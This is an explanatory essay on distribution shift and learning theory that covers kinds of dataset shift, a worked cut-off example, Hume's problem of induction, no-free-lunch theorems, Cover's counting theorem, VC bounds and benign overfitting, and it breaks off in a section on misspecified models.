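# Distribution shift and the gap between a learned model and the true process: why a perfect fit can fail as more data arrives

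## A model that fits its data and the process that produced them

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model's training data came from and the distribution the model is later used on. It is one of several reasons why a model that classifies every early example correctly can go on to make many mistakes. There may have been too few early examples to show whether the model was accurate. The model may have been of the wrong kind, so that no amount of data could make it right. Sometimes retraining a model on a larger dataset also makes it worse.

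Supervised learning builds predictors from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a patient's symptoms or the words of an email, with a label $y$, such as "ill" or "spam". Theorists model these pairs as draws from an unknown joint probability distribution $P(x,y)$, called the data-generating process. They usually also assume that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, illustrate this with the eligible voters of the United States. An i.i.d. sample would require repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random, each time from the whole population. Real surveys fall short of this because some people are unreachable, some decline to answer, and the population changes.

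*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, a paper about machine learning in social settings, denies outright that such a distribution exists. An earlier version, *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings* (2024), explains that games of chance are misleading examples because the odds of a roulette wheel stay stable as one learns more, which is why casinos use roulette. It is hard to see what would keep the odds stable in this way for loan applicants. The objection is fair but matters little here, because a reader who distrusts the phrase "data-generating process" can replace it with "the population the examples came from" and treat a shift as a change of population.

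### Fitting a rule and testing it

A learning method takes the examples and returns a rule $h$ from its model class, the set of rules it is able to return. All straight-line boundaries would be one such class. A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each prediction. The simplest, the zero-one loss, charges 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. What the user cares about is the risk, the expected loss on new cases:

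$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Under the zero-one loss this is the share of new cases that the rule gets wrong. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has $P$. What anyone can compute is the training error, the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand:

$$\hat R_n(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the risk as what one would see on an infinite stream of further examples from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht connect the two quantities with an identity they cheerfully call a tautology:

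$$R(h)=\hat R_n(h)+\big(R(h)-\hat R_n(h)\big)$$

Fitting shrinks the first term, but even a perfect fit gives no direct information about the term in brackets, called the generalization gap. A small gap is not enough either, because a rule that outputs 0 for every input generalizes well but is almost always useless.

Finding the rule with the fewest training mistakes is computationally very hard, even for linear rules. Most methods therefore minimise a smoother substitute, such as the squared loss. Practitioners hope that this also reduces the number of mistakes, but it may not.

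Training error tends to understate a rule's error on new cases, because the learner picked the rule for doing well on the training examples. The usual remedy is to set some examples aside, fit the rule on the rest, and count its mistakes on the held-out examples. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) credits this practice with much of the field's rapid progress, but notes that it requires the held-out examples to come from the same distribution as the future cases.

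*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, illustrates that condition with a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company could easily get blood from patients but not from healthy older men, so it used university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, all unrelated to the disease. A test on held-out samples from the same two groups would have confirmed the near-perfect score.

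A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the true rule or distribution. In the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the editors Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues describe a misspecified model as too simple to express the target function. A misspecified class can still contain a rule that fits every example so far.

### Three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

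$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the input, and $P(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs within each class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes while the one it multiplies stays fixed.

Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y\mid x)$. Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

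Label shift changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x\mid y)$. Suppose that 100 people in a thousand have an infection, and that 90 of them run a fever, as do 90 of the 900 healthy people. Half of the feverish people are then infected. If the infection becomes rarer, so that only 10 people in a thousand have it, and the fever rate in each group stays the same, then 9 infected people and 99 healthy people have a fever. The probability that a feverish person is infected, $P(y\mid x)$, has fallen from 50% to about 8%.

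Concept shift changes the relation of label to input itself. Names for soft drinks in the United States are a harmless example, since the right word for the same drink depends on the region. A graver one comes from *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review. At one US hospital, COVID cases altered the old relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true sepsis cases declined, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm. (Strictly, this was a mixture. Fever presumably became more common as well as less informative about sepsis, and real cases seldom stay inside one box.)

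Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the competing usages and found that some contradicted each other. One earlier paper defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the reverse of the usual meaning. Label shift also goes by "prior probability shift", "target shift", "global drift" and several other names.

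Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the definitions to causes. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input causes the label, such as card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They reserve label shift for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The distinction matters because the data often can't show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

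The fever example shows why. If the later data come without labels, a clinic sees only that 108 people in a thousand now have a fever, down from 180. If the infection has become rarer, about 10 people are infected. If instead fevers have become rarer for some outside reason and a fever still means a 50% chance of infection, then about 65 are infected, 54 with a fever and 11 without. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so the clinic can tell them apart only if it knows how the symptom arises.

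Arbitrary shift is even worse, because it can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of the labels "cat" and "dog" being swapped overnight while the photographs stay the same. Every remedy for shift therefore relies on an assumption about what has not changed, and the common assumptions are narrow. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as the most popular. It also reports the criticism that neither is sufficient by itself for common tasks, and uses a broader assumption that covers both.

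### The cut-off example

In a toy example, the input $x is a single number, and the true label is 1 when $x$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Each model in the class has a single cut-off and outputs 1 above it and 0 below it. The class is misspecified because a single cut-off cannot match both edges of the interval.

Early inputs are uniform on 0 to 0.8, so every value in that range is equally likely. A cut-off at 0.3 makes no mistakes on the training data or on any number of new cases from the same source, because the true rule's upper edge lies above 0.8, where no early input falls. Its perfect score on a held-out test from that source is therefore correct.

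Then the inputs become uniform on 0 to 1. The same rule outputs 1 between 0.8 and 1, where the true label is 0, so it misclassifies 20% of cases. Only the input distribution has changed, which makes this a covariate shift. The table compares it with two other changes to the same problem.

| What happens to the early source | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | Share of 1s | Error of the cut-off at 0.3 |
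|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | same | same | same | 62.5% | 0% |
| Covariate shift: inputs spread to 0–1 | changes | same | changes | 50% | 20% |
| Label shift: 1s become rare | changes | same | same | 20% | 0% |
| Concept shift: the lower edge of the truth moves to 0.4 | same | changes | changes | 50% | 12.5% |

In the label-shift row, unlike in the fever example, $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same because the two classes never overlap, so each input has one certain label however common the classes are. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a change in class frequencies then meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. To avoid this ambiguity, they call a change covariate shift only if $P(x\mid y)$ also changes. It does in the cut-off example, where the 0s now come from two places instead of one.

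The shift triggered the 20% error, but the model class makes it permanent. Lowering the cut-off from 0.3 misclassifies more 0s, and raising it adds errors on 1s faster than it removes errors at the top. No single cut-off has an error below 20% on the new inputs, so refitting on fresh data doesn't help. A class with two cut-offs could reach zero error, but only with fresh data, because the early examples include none above 0.8 and any upper edge from there upwards fits them equally well. Storkey argues that covariate shift is harmless when the model of $P(y\mid x)$ is true. That is correct, but a learner also has to find the true model, and it can't do so in a region without examples. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, has the same limitation.

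### Three meanings of "worse with more data"

People say that a model "got worse as more data came in" to describe three different situations. The first distinction is whether the model is frozen, meaning nobody changes it while new cases arrive, or refitted on the growing dataset.

A frozen model can start making mistakes even when the source of its data hasn't changed. Suppose inputs are still uniform on 0 to 0.8 and the true cut-off is still 0.3, but the learner has only four examples: 0.10 and 0.22 with label 0, and 0.70 and 0.75 with label 1. It puts its cut-off halfway between the two groups, at 0.46. The training error is zero, but the risk is 20%, because every input between 0.3 and 0.46 gets the wrong label. A model with that risk has a 41% chance of classifying four new cases without a mistake, and about a 1% chance of classifying twenty. A perfect record therefore becomes less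 likely as cases accumulate, although the risk stays the same. The covariate shift also produced a risk of 20%, so someone who only watched the error rate could not tell the two problems apart. The remedy is different, because here refitting with more data would move the cut-off towards 0.3 and the risk towards zero.

A frozen model's expected error can also rise when the source of its data changes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged clinical models for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation deployed them. One ranks patients by their risk of sepsis. The chance that it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random one who does not was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 afterwards. Its calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs, worsened sooner. The calibration slope,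 which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69 over the same periods.

The continued decline suggests that the source of the data was changing, since a validation set that overstated performance could explain only a single drop on deployment. Missing and late inputs were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than patient demographics were. These are only associations, from an observational study of four systems in one organisation.

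The surprising case is the refitted model. Here someone trains again on the enlarged dataset, and the new rule has a higher risk than the old one had. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, make the idea precise. Let $A(S_n)$ be the rule that learner $A$ returns from a training set $S_n$ of $n$ i.i.d. examples. Average its risk over all the training sets of that size that could have turned up:

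$$\bar R_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{S_n\sim P^n}\big[R(A(S_n))\big]$$

The learning curve plots this average against $n$. Any one refit can go wrong because of an unlucky batch of examples, but averaging removes the effect of luck. Every example also comes from the distribution on which the risk is measured, so there is no distribution shift. It therefore seems that more examples could only help.

Most people in the field believe that a model's expected error falls as its training set grows. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) reports that the large majority of researchers and practitioners its authors talked to took this for granted. That evidence is informal, but Loog and Viering also found the belief in print several times. The belief is false. For some learners, expected error rises as data is added, and for some it never comes back down.

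Detecting this requires comparing successive models, which routine monitoring of a single model does not do. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, 2019) proposes a remedy based on this comparison, in which a model trained on new data replaces the older one only after the two have been compared. Both models must be tested on the same fresh data. If each is scored on data from its own time, a change in the source of the data can be mistaken for a change in the model.

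## Why separating the early samples proves little: from Hume to the counting theorems

The learner with only four examples fit them all perfectly but had a risk of 20%. More examples would have exposed the problem, provided they came from the same source as the first four. Long before classifiers existed, philosophers argued about whether anyone is entitled to expect later cases to come from the same source as earlier ones. Statisticians have not settled the argument. They assume some connection between early and later cases, then work out how much we can infer from a perfect fit if that assumption holds.

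### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing. All the bread he had eaten had nourished him, but a conclusion about the next loaf needs an argument, and he could think of only two kinds. The first is a proof, as in geometry, which shows that the opposite is contradictory. But nature could change without contradiction, so something that looks like snow could fall from the clouds and taste of salt. The second is an argument from experience, but experience bears on the future only if the future resembles the past, which is what is in doubt.

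Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this supposition the Uniformity Principle. She stresses that Hume never disputed that people draw such inferences. He thought that they do so out of habit and that no reasoning supports the step.

Hume also asked why many trials can support a conclusion that one trial cannot. Eggs look alike, yet nobody judges the taste of all eggs from one, and we become confident only after a long run of uniform trials. Hume could find no reasoning to justify this added confidence, since the hundredth trial is no different from the first. The counting arguments below provide such reasoning, but they rely on an assumption that Hume would have questioned.

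In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well. But they contradict each other about the first new emerald examined after $t$.

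Goodman's reply to the obvious objection, that "grue" is a rigged word with a date hidden in it, was that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that even if somebody assured us that continuing past patterns is justified, we still wouldn't know which pattern to continue.

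The cut-off example contains a less contrived pair of this kind. The rules "1 above 0.3" and "1 between 0.3 and 0.8" agree on every early input and disagree above 0.8. In this case the second rule is the true one, although its upper limit looks like an odd exception.

### What exchangeability assumes

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, found a precise way to state what a forecaster who learns from frequencies takes for granted. Call beliefs about a series of observations exchangeable if reordering the series never changes its probability. For balls from an urn, white-then-black must be as probable as black-then-white. De Finetti's theorem is that exchangeable beliefs about an unending series of yes-or-no observations always have the form

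$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

where $k$ is the number of yeses among the $n$ observations. The forecaster reasons as if the observations were i.i.d. with a fixed but unknown frequency $\theta$, and $\mu$ describes the forecaster's beliefs about that frequency.

The series must be infinite, because the equivalence fails for finite ones, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes. If we draw both balls from an urn containing one white and one black, the two orders are equally probable. But no mixture of i.i.d. draws behaves like this, because any frequency that allows both colours also allows two whites.

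Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural formalisation of Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Exchangeability can make learning possible. If every frequency is equally credible at the start, then after $k$ whites in $n$ draws the probability that the next ball is white is $(k+1)/(n+2)$ (Laplace's rule of succession). This probability rises from 2/3 after one white ball in one draw to 101/102, or about 99%, after a hundred in a hundred, which is one answer to the puzzle about the eggs.

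Exchangeability doesn't solve the grue problem, because it constrains predictions only after one has chosen a vocabulary. Someone with exchangeable beliefs about "green" and "blue" can't single out a switch at $t$, because a run of greens followed by a run of blues is no more probable than the same colours in any other order. But if those beliefs are exchangeable for "grue" and "bleen" instead, then after seeing a hundred grue stones the same person expects exactly that switch.

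Exchangeability also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will learn from the data. A forecaster who is certain that $\theta=1/2$ has exchangeable beliefs, but after a hundred white balls still gives the next one a 50% chance of being white. This forecaster considers every sequence of a given length equally probable, so past draws carry no information about future ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

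David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, describe how learning algorithms perform when every possible labelling is equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction, such as "always tasty" or "the opposite of yesterday", is right every day in exactly one history and wrong every day in exactly one other. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three, so averaged over all eight, it is wrong half the time.

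Classification works the same way. Suppose that bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two options for each, so that there are eight kinds. A learner sees the labels of six. The other two kinds can have four possible pairs of labels, and whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one pair, one right under two, and neither right under the last. In general, if $A(S)$ is the rule that learner $A$ returns from sample $S$, and $L_{\bar S}$ is its error on inputs outside the sample, then

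$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim U}\big[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12$$

when $U$ gives every true labelling $f$ the same probability.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Choosing the rule that does best on held-out examples would then be no more formally justified than choosing the one that does worst. His later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to scientists. If two scientists choose differently among the same favourite algorithms, there is no a priori reason to prefer one's hypothesis to the other's.

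The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the uniform distribution. Making all labellings equally probable assumes that each unseen case's label is a coin flip, whatever the learner has seen. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that learning is impossible in this scenario, and that the only chance is to exclude such cases.

Wolpert defended the uniform distribution by arguing that anyone who prefers another has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is his, because his claim depends on the uniform distribution and he has not justified it. They also doubt that it means much to say that learning problems arise in the universe with objective probabilities. Even "uniform" is ambiguous, since Laplace's rule comes from a distribution that is uniform over frequencies, while Wolpert's is uniform over sequences. In *The Implications of the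 No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2023) objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict the version over frequencies. Even if they do, this is an argument from experience, so it cannot help show what one may conclude before having any.

A weaker result holds without the uniform distribution. For every method that turns data alone into predictions, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, and some true labelling gives the learner an expected risk of at least 1/4. This is because at least half the inputs remain unseen, and a learner does no better than chance on those when averaged over all possible labellings. A second learner that happens to favour the true labelling has a risk of zero.

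Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves argue that most standard algorithms do not work from data alone, because the user also supplies a model class, which encodes the assumptions. The standard method, empirical risk minimization, returns the rule in the class with the fewest training mistakes. For a finite class $H$ and i.i.d. data, its expected risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2n)}$, whatever the true distribution. The opposite method, which returns the rule with the *most* training mistakes, approaches the risk of the worst rule in the class at the same rate. Relative to the class, then, there is good reason to prefer empirical risk minimization.

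This seems right, but it is a limited claim, as they say themselves. Someone still has to justify the class and the i.i.d. assumption, and the regress of justifications leads back to Hume. In the cut-off example, the guarantee holds on the new inputs, but it only leads the learner to the best single cut-off, which is wrong 20% of the time.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a predictor that avoids both the restricted class and the i.i.d. assumption. It considers every process $\nu$ that a computer program can describe, including processes that change halfway through. It weights each by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, and predicts with the mixture:

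$$M(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole sequence so far. A change in the source of the data is one more hypothesis about the sequence, so the data have no fixed distribution to shift away from.

The guarantee takes one line to derive. If the true process $\mu$ is among those in the sum, then $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every sequence. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

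The left side is the predictor's total loss, where the loss on each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. If the shortest program for the true process has 1,000 bits, then over the entire future the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the true process from the start.

That guarantee assumes that the truth is computable, and it depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. In an ordinary language, a grue-like hypothesis needs extra bits to specify when the switch happens. A switch at step 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits, so the hypothesis starts with roughly a millionth of the weight of its plain rival. In a language with "grue" built in, the plain rival needs the extra bits instead.

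No computer can run the predictor exactly. This limitation is unavoidable, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald show by recalling an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The sequence is built by running the predictor and making each next symbol the opposite of its prediction. The result is computable, so another algorithm predicts it perfectly, while the original predictor is wrong at every step.

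The bound also limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. A hypothesis that matches the truth except in the one case where a mistake is very harmful keeps all its weight relative to the truth until that case arrives. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption removes distribution shift as a formal category, but early data can still fail to separate a wrong hypothesis from the true one.

### How often meaningless labels are separable

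Most learning theory assumes i.i.d. examples and a restricted class of models. Under these assumptions, how much evidence a perfect fit provides depends largely on how many different labelings of the sample the class can fit. Linear boundaries are a good first case.

The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, labels an input $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of adjustable weights. Its boundary is a plane through the origin. Whenever it mislabels an example $(x,y)$, it replaces $w$ with $w+yx$. If some plane through the origin separates the examples with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and no input is longer than $R$, then the perceptron, starting from $w=0$, makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ corrections.

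To see why, let $u$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the separating plane, pointing to the positive side. Each correction raises $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$. It raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $R^2$, because corrections happen only when $w$ points the wrong way for that example. After $M$ corrections, therefore,

$$M\gamma\;\le\; w\cdot u\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\;\le\; R\sqrt{M}$$

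and $M$ cannot exceed $(R/\gamma)^2$. So the perceptron always finds a perfect fit if there is one. This is a statement about the training examples only, and it holds just as well if their labels are nonsense.

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Thomas Cover (1964) worked out for the US Air Force how often nonsense labels allow a perfect fit. The usually cited version appeared a year later. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent. There are $2^N$ ways to label them with two classes. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labelings for which some plane through the origin separates the classes.

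Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add one point to the $N$ and consider any separable labelling of the old ones. If some separating plane passes exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. A plane that must pass through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so the labellings that double number $C(N,d-1)$. Hence

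$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$$

A single point has two labellings, both separable. Repeating the step from there gives the total, and dividing by $2^N$ gives the probability that coin-flip labels are separable:

$$P(N,d)=2^{-(N-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

(The count itself is much older. Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in 1826 for two and three dimensions.)

Cover's report also treats a question closer to prediction. Given a perfect fit, when does it settle the label of a new point? He calls the point ambiguous if one separating plane labels it $+1$ and another labels it $-1$. By the argument about tilting, this happens exactly when some separating plane passes through the point, so averaged over all separable labellings the chance is $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$. For ten dimensions the two formulas give:

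| Number of points | Chance that coin-flip labels are separable | Chance that a new point is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 50% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.05% | 28% |

With ten points, a perfect fit is certain whatever the labels are, so it provides no evidence. Twenty points, or two per adjustable weight, is what Cover calls the capacity, and random labels can still be fit perfectly half the time. With forty points, random labels can be fit only about once in 1,900 tries, so a perfect fit is strong evidence that the labels are related to the inputs. It is much weaker evidence for any particular plane, because the planes that fit all forty points still give conflicting labels to more than a quarter of new points.

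Cover warns that his analysis leaves out two things that help in practice. Real examples tend to cluster by class, and training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. But his count also covers curved boundaries, as long as their formula is linear in its weights. A quadratic surface over ten measurements has 66 weights, counting the constant, the measurements themselves, and their squares and products. It can separate any labelling of 66 points in suitably general position, and half the labellings of 132. Anyone who keeps adding features until a boundary separates the classes should therefore expect to succeed, even if the features have no real relation to the classes.

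### The price of choosing among many rules

Separability concerns whether the labels are random, but the user wants to know the rule's risk. For a finite class, working that out takes only a few steps.

A rule with risk above $\varepsilon$ labels one random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all of $n$ independent examples correctly with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. This is also a reply to Hume's question about the eggs. If the draws are i.i.d., a hundred trials differ from one because a bad rule is much less likely to pass all hundred by luck than to pass a single trial.

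But the learner didn't fix its rule beforehand. It searched the class $H$ for one that fits. The class contains at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the probability that *any* of them fits perfectly is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Set this equal to a small tolerance $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class with no training errors satisfies

$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

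For a class of $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 34% with 50 examples and 1.7% with 1,000. For a single rule that someone fixed before seeing the data, $\ln|H|$ is zero and the bound is about $3/n$, which gives 6% and 0.3%. The data and the perfect record may be identical in both cases, but the first bound is larger because the learner searched a million rules. If a million rules all guess at random, one of them on average gets the first 20 labels right, and a learner that looks for a perfect fit will find it.

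The tolerance $\delta$ describes how often the method misleads over many samples, not the probability that this particular rule is bad given this particular sample. Henderson reports a similar warning from the philosopher Ian Hacking that, when we infer a population from a sample, a procedure that is usually right need not make its conclusion credible on each occasion.

Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules, since a cut-off can sit anywhere on the line. Around 1970 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found that the important quantity is the number of different labellings the rules can produce on a given number of points. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs with 1s above and 0s below have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can label the left of two points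 1 and the right one 0. Intervals with 1s inside have a VC dimension of 2, because none can label three points 1, 0, 1 in order. Planes through the origin in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 10, but by Cover's formula they can still separate 2,046 of the 2,048 labellings of eleven points. A class can therefore fit almost every labelling of a set slightly larger than its VC dimension.

Past that number, the count of labellings grows only like a power of $n$, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with every point. The proof of the bound imagines a second sample of $n$ examples next to the real one. A bad rule with no mistakes on the first would probably make many on the second, and on these $2n$ points even an infinite class has only finitely many distinct rules. If $\Pi(2n)$ is their largest possible number, a standard version of the bound for rules with no training errors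 is

$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{2}{n}\Big(\log_2\Pi(2n)+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)$$

For planes in ten dimensions, $\Pi(2n)$ is Cover's $C(2n,10)$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 2.3% at 10,000 examples and 17% at 1,000. At 50 examples it exceeds 100%, so it rules out no error rate. These figures are pessimistic because the bound has to hold for the worst distribution and the worst choice among the rules that fit the sample perfectly.

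### Held-out examples

A held-out test avoids most of this problem. The rule is fixed once training ends, so a bound computed from fresh examples doesn't depend on how large the class was or how long the search took. If a rule makes no mistakes on 1,000 held-out cases, the $3/n$ bound on its error rate is 0.3%, even if its class can fit anything.

Once someone uses the held-out examples to choose a rule, the error bound again depends on the number of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a learner that trains $m$ algorithms on half of its $n$ examples and keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes on the other half. Its expected risk exceeds that of the best of the $m$ by at most $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$, which is about 7 percentage points with 1,000 examples and a hundred algorithms. Because the bound depends on $m$ only through its logarithm, comparing a few more candidates raises it only slightly,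 but a benchmark that a whole field uses for years is no longer quite a held-out test.

They illustrate the method with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If no two examples share an input, the rule makes no training errors, so its training error gives no indication of how well it will do on new inputs. A held-out set can show whether a vote among the 5 or 50 nearest examples would do better.

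None of the bounds above helps when the source changes. Each assumes i.i.d. examples, which is what allows the probabilities for single examples to be multiplied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that one can relax this assumption to a stationary source but not much further. Like the startup's blood test, an image classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the background, passes a held-out test while the shortcut still works.

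### Perfect fits to random labels, and harmless ones

By the 2010s, neural networks had made a simple reading of these bounds untenable. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes with a random one. An ordinary network still learned all 50,000 random labels, but it was right on about 10% of new images, which is chance. With the true labels, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly and was right on about 86% of new images.

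Training error was zero both times, so it could not show whether a network had learned anything. Neither could the VC dimension, because the class of rules was the same. If a class can fit any labels on the training set, its VC bound guarantees nothing, yet the network trained on true labels predicted well.

A version of the cut-off example shows how this is possible. Let inputs be uniform on 0 to 0.8 with a true cut-off at 0.3, and flip 10% of all labels at random, in the training data and in new cases alike. No rule can now have a risk below 10%. Consider three rules that reproduce every training label, including the flipped ones:

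- One repeats the recorded label at each training input and outputs 0 everywhere else. Its risk is 60%, since that is the share of 1s among new labels.
- The nearest-neighbour rule spreads each flipped label over the surrounding inputs. It errs when exactly one of two labels, the neighbour's or the new one, is a flipped one, so with many examples its risk approaches $2\times0.1\times0.9$, or 18%.
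- The third uses the true cut-off, with an exception at each exact training input that has a flipped label. A new input almost never lands on one of those points, so its risk is 10%, the best possible.

All three fit noise, which textbooks long treated as a fault, but in the third, fitting noise does no harm. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) gave this effect its usual name in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*. They studied linear models with more coefficients than examples, where many solutions fit the data exactly, and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This solution can predict almost as well as the true model if the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many others, and these minor directions far outnumber the examples. The noise then spreads across the minor directions, where it hardly affects predictions. Double descent, in which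 test error rises and then falls again as a model grows, is a related effect.

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this requires a new theory. In place of a hard limit on the class, one can allow very flexible rules and give simpler ones more weight, much as Solomonoff did. The counting argument barely changes. If a rule takes $L$ bits to describe, in a code chosen before seeing the data, $L\ln 2$ replaces $\ln|H|$:

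$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

In principle, this bound separates Zhang and colleagues' two cases. A rule that reproduces $n$ coin-flip labels almost always needs about $n$ bits, so the bound stays near 69% or above however much data there is. Real labels may allow a much shorter description, and then the bound falls as $n$ grows. Such a description is hard to find for a network with millions of weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) managed it for language models by compressing them heavily, and obtained the first bounds for pretrained language models that were better than guessing.

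Whether overfitting is benign depends on the data source as well as the model. In Bartlett and colleagues' setting, the fitted noise does no harm because inputs hardly vary along the directions that contain it. If later inputs vary more along those directions, the noise starts to affect the predictions, even though the model has not changed.

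## Models of the wrong kind, from the 1960s to now

Benign overfitting happens in models flexible enough to fit anything. A class of models can also be too small to contain the true process, like the class of single cut-offs. From the 1960s onwards, statisticians worked out what a model from such a class converges to with unlimited data.

### The closest wrong model

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, picks the member of the class that gives the observed data the highest probability. Where this leads depends on how far each member $q$ is from the true distribution $p$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

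$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right]$$

This is the average extra log loss of someone who predicts with $q$ instead of $p$. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q]=\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]-D(p\,\|\,q)$$

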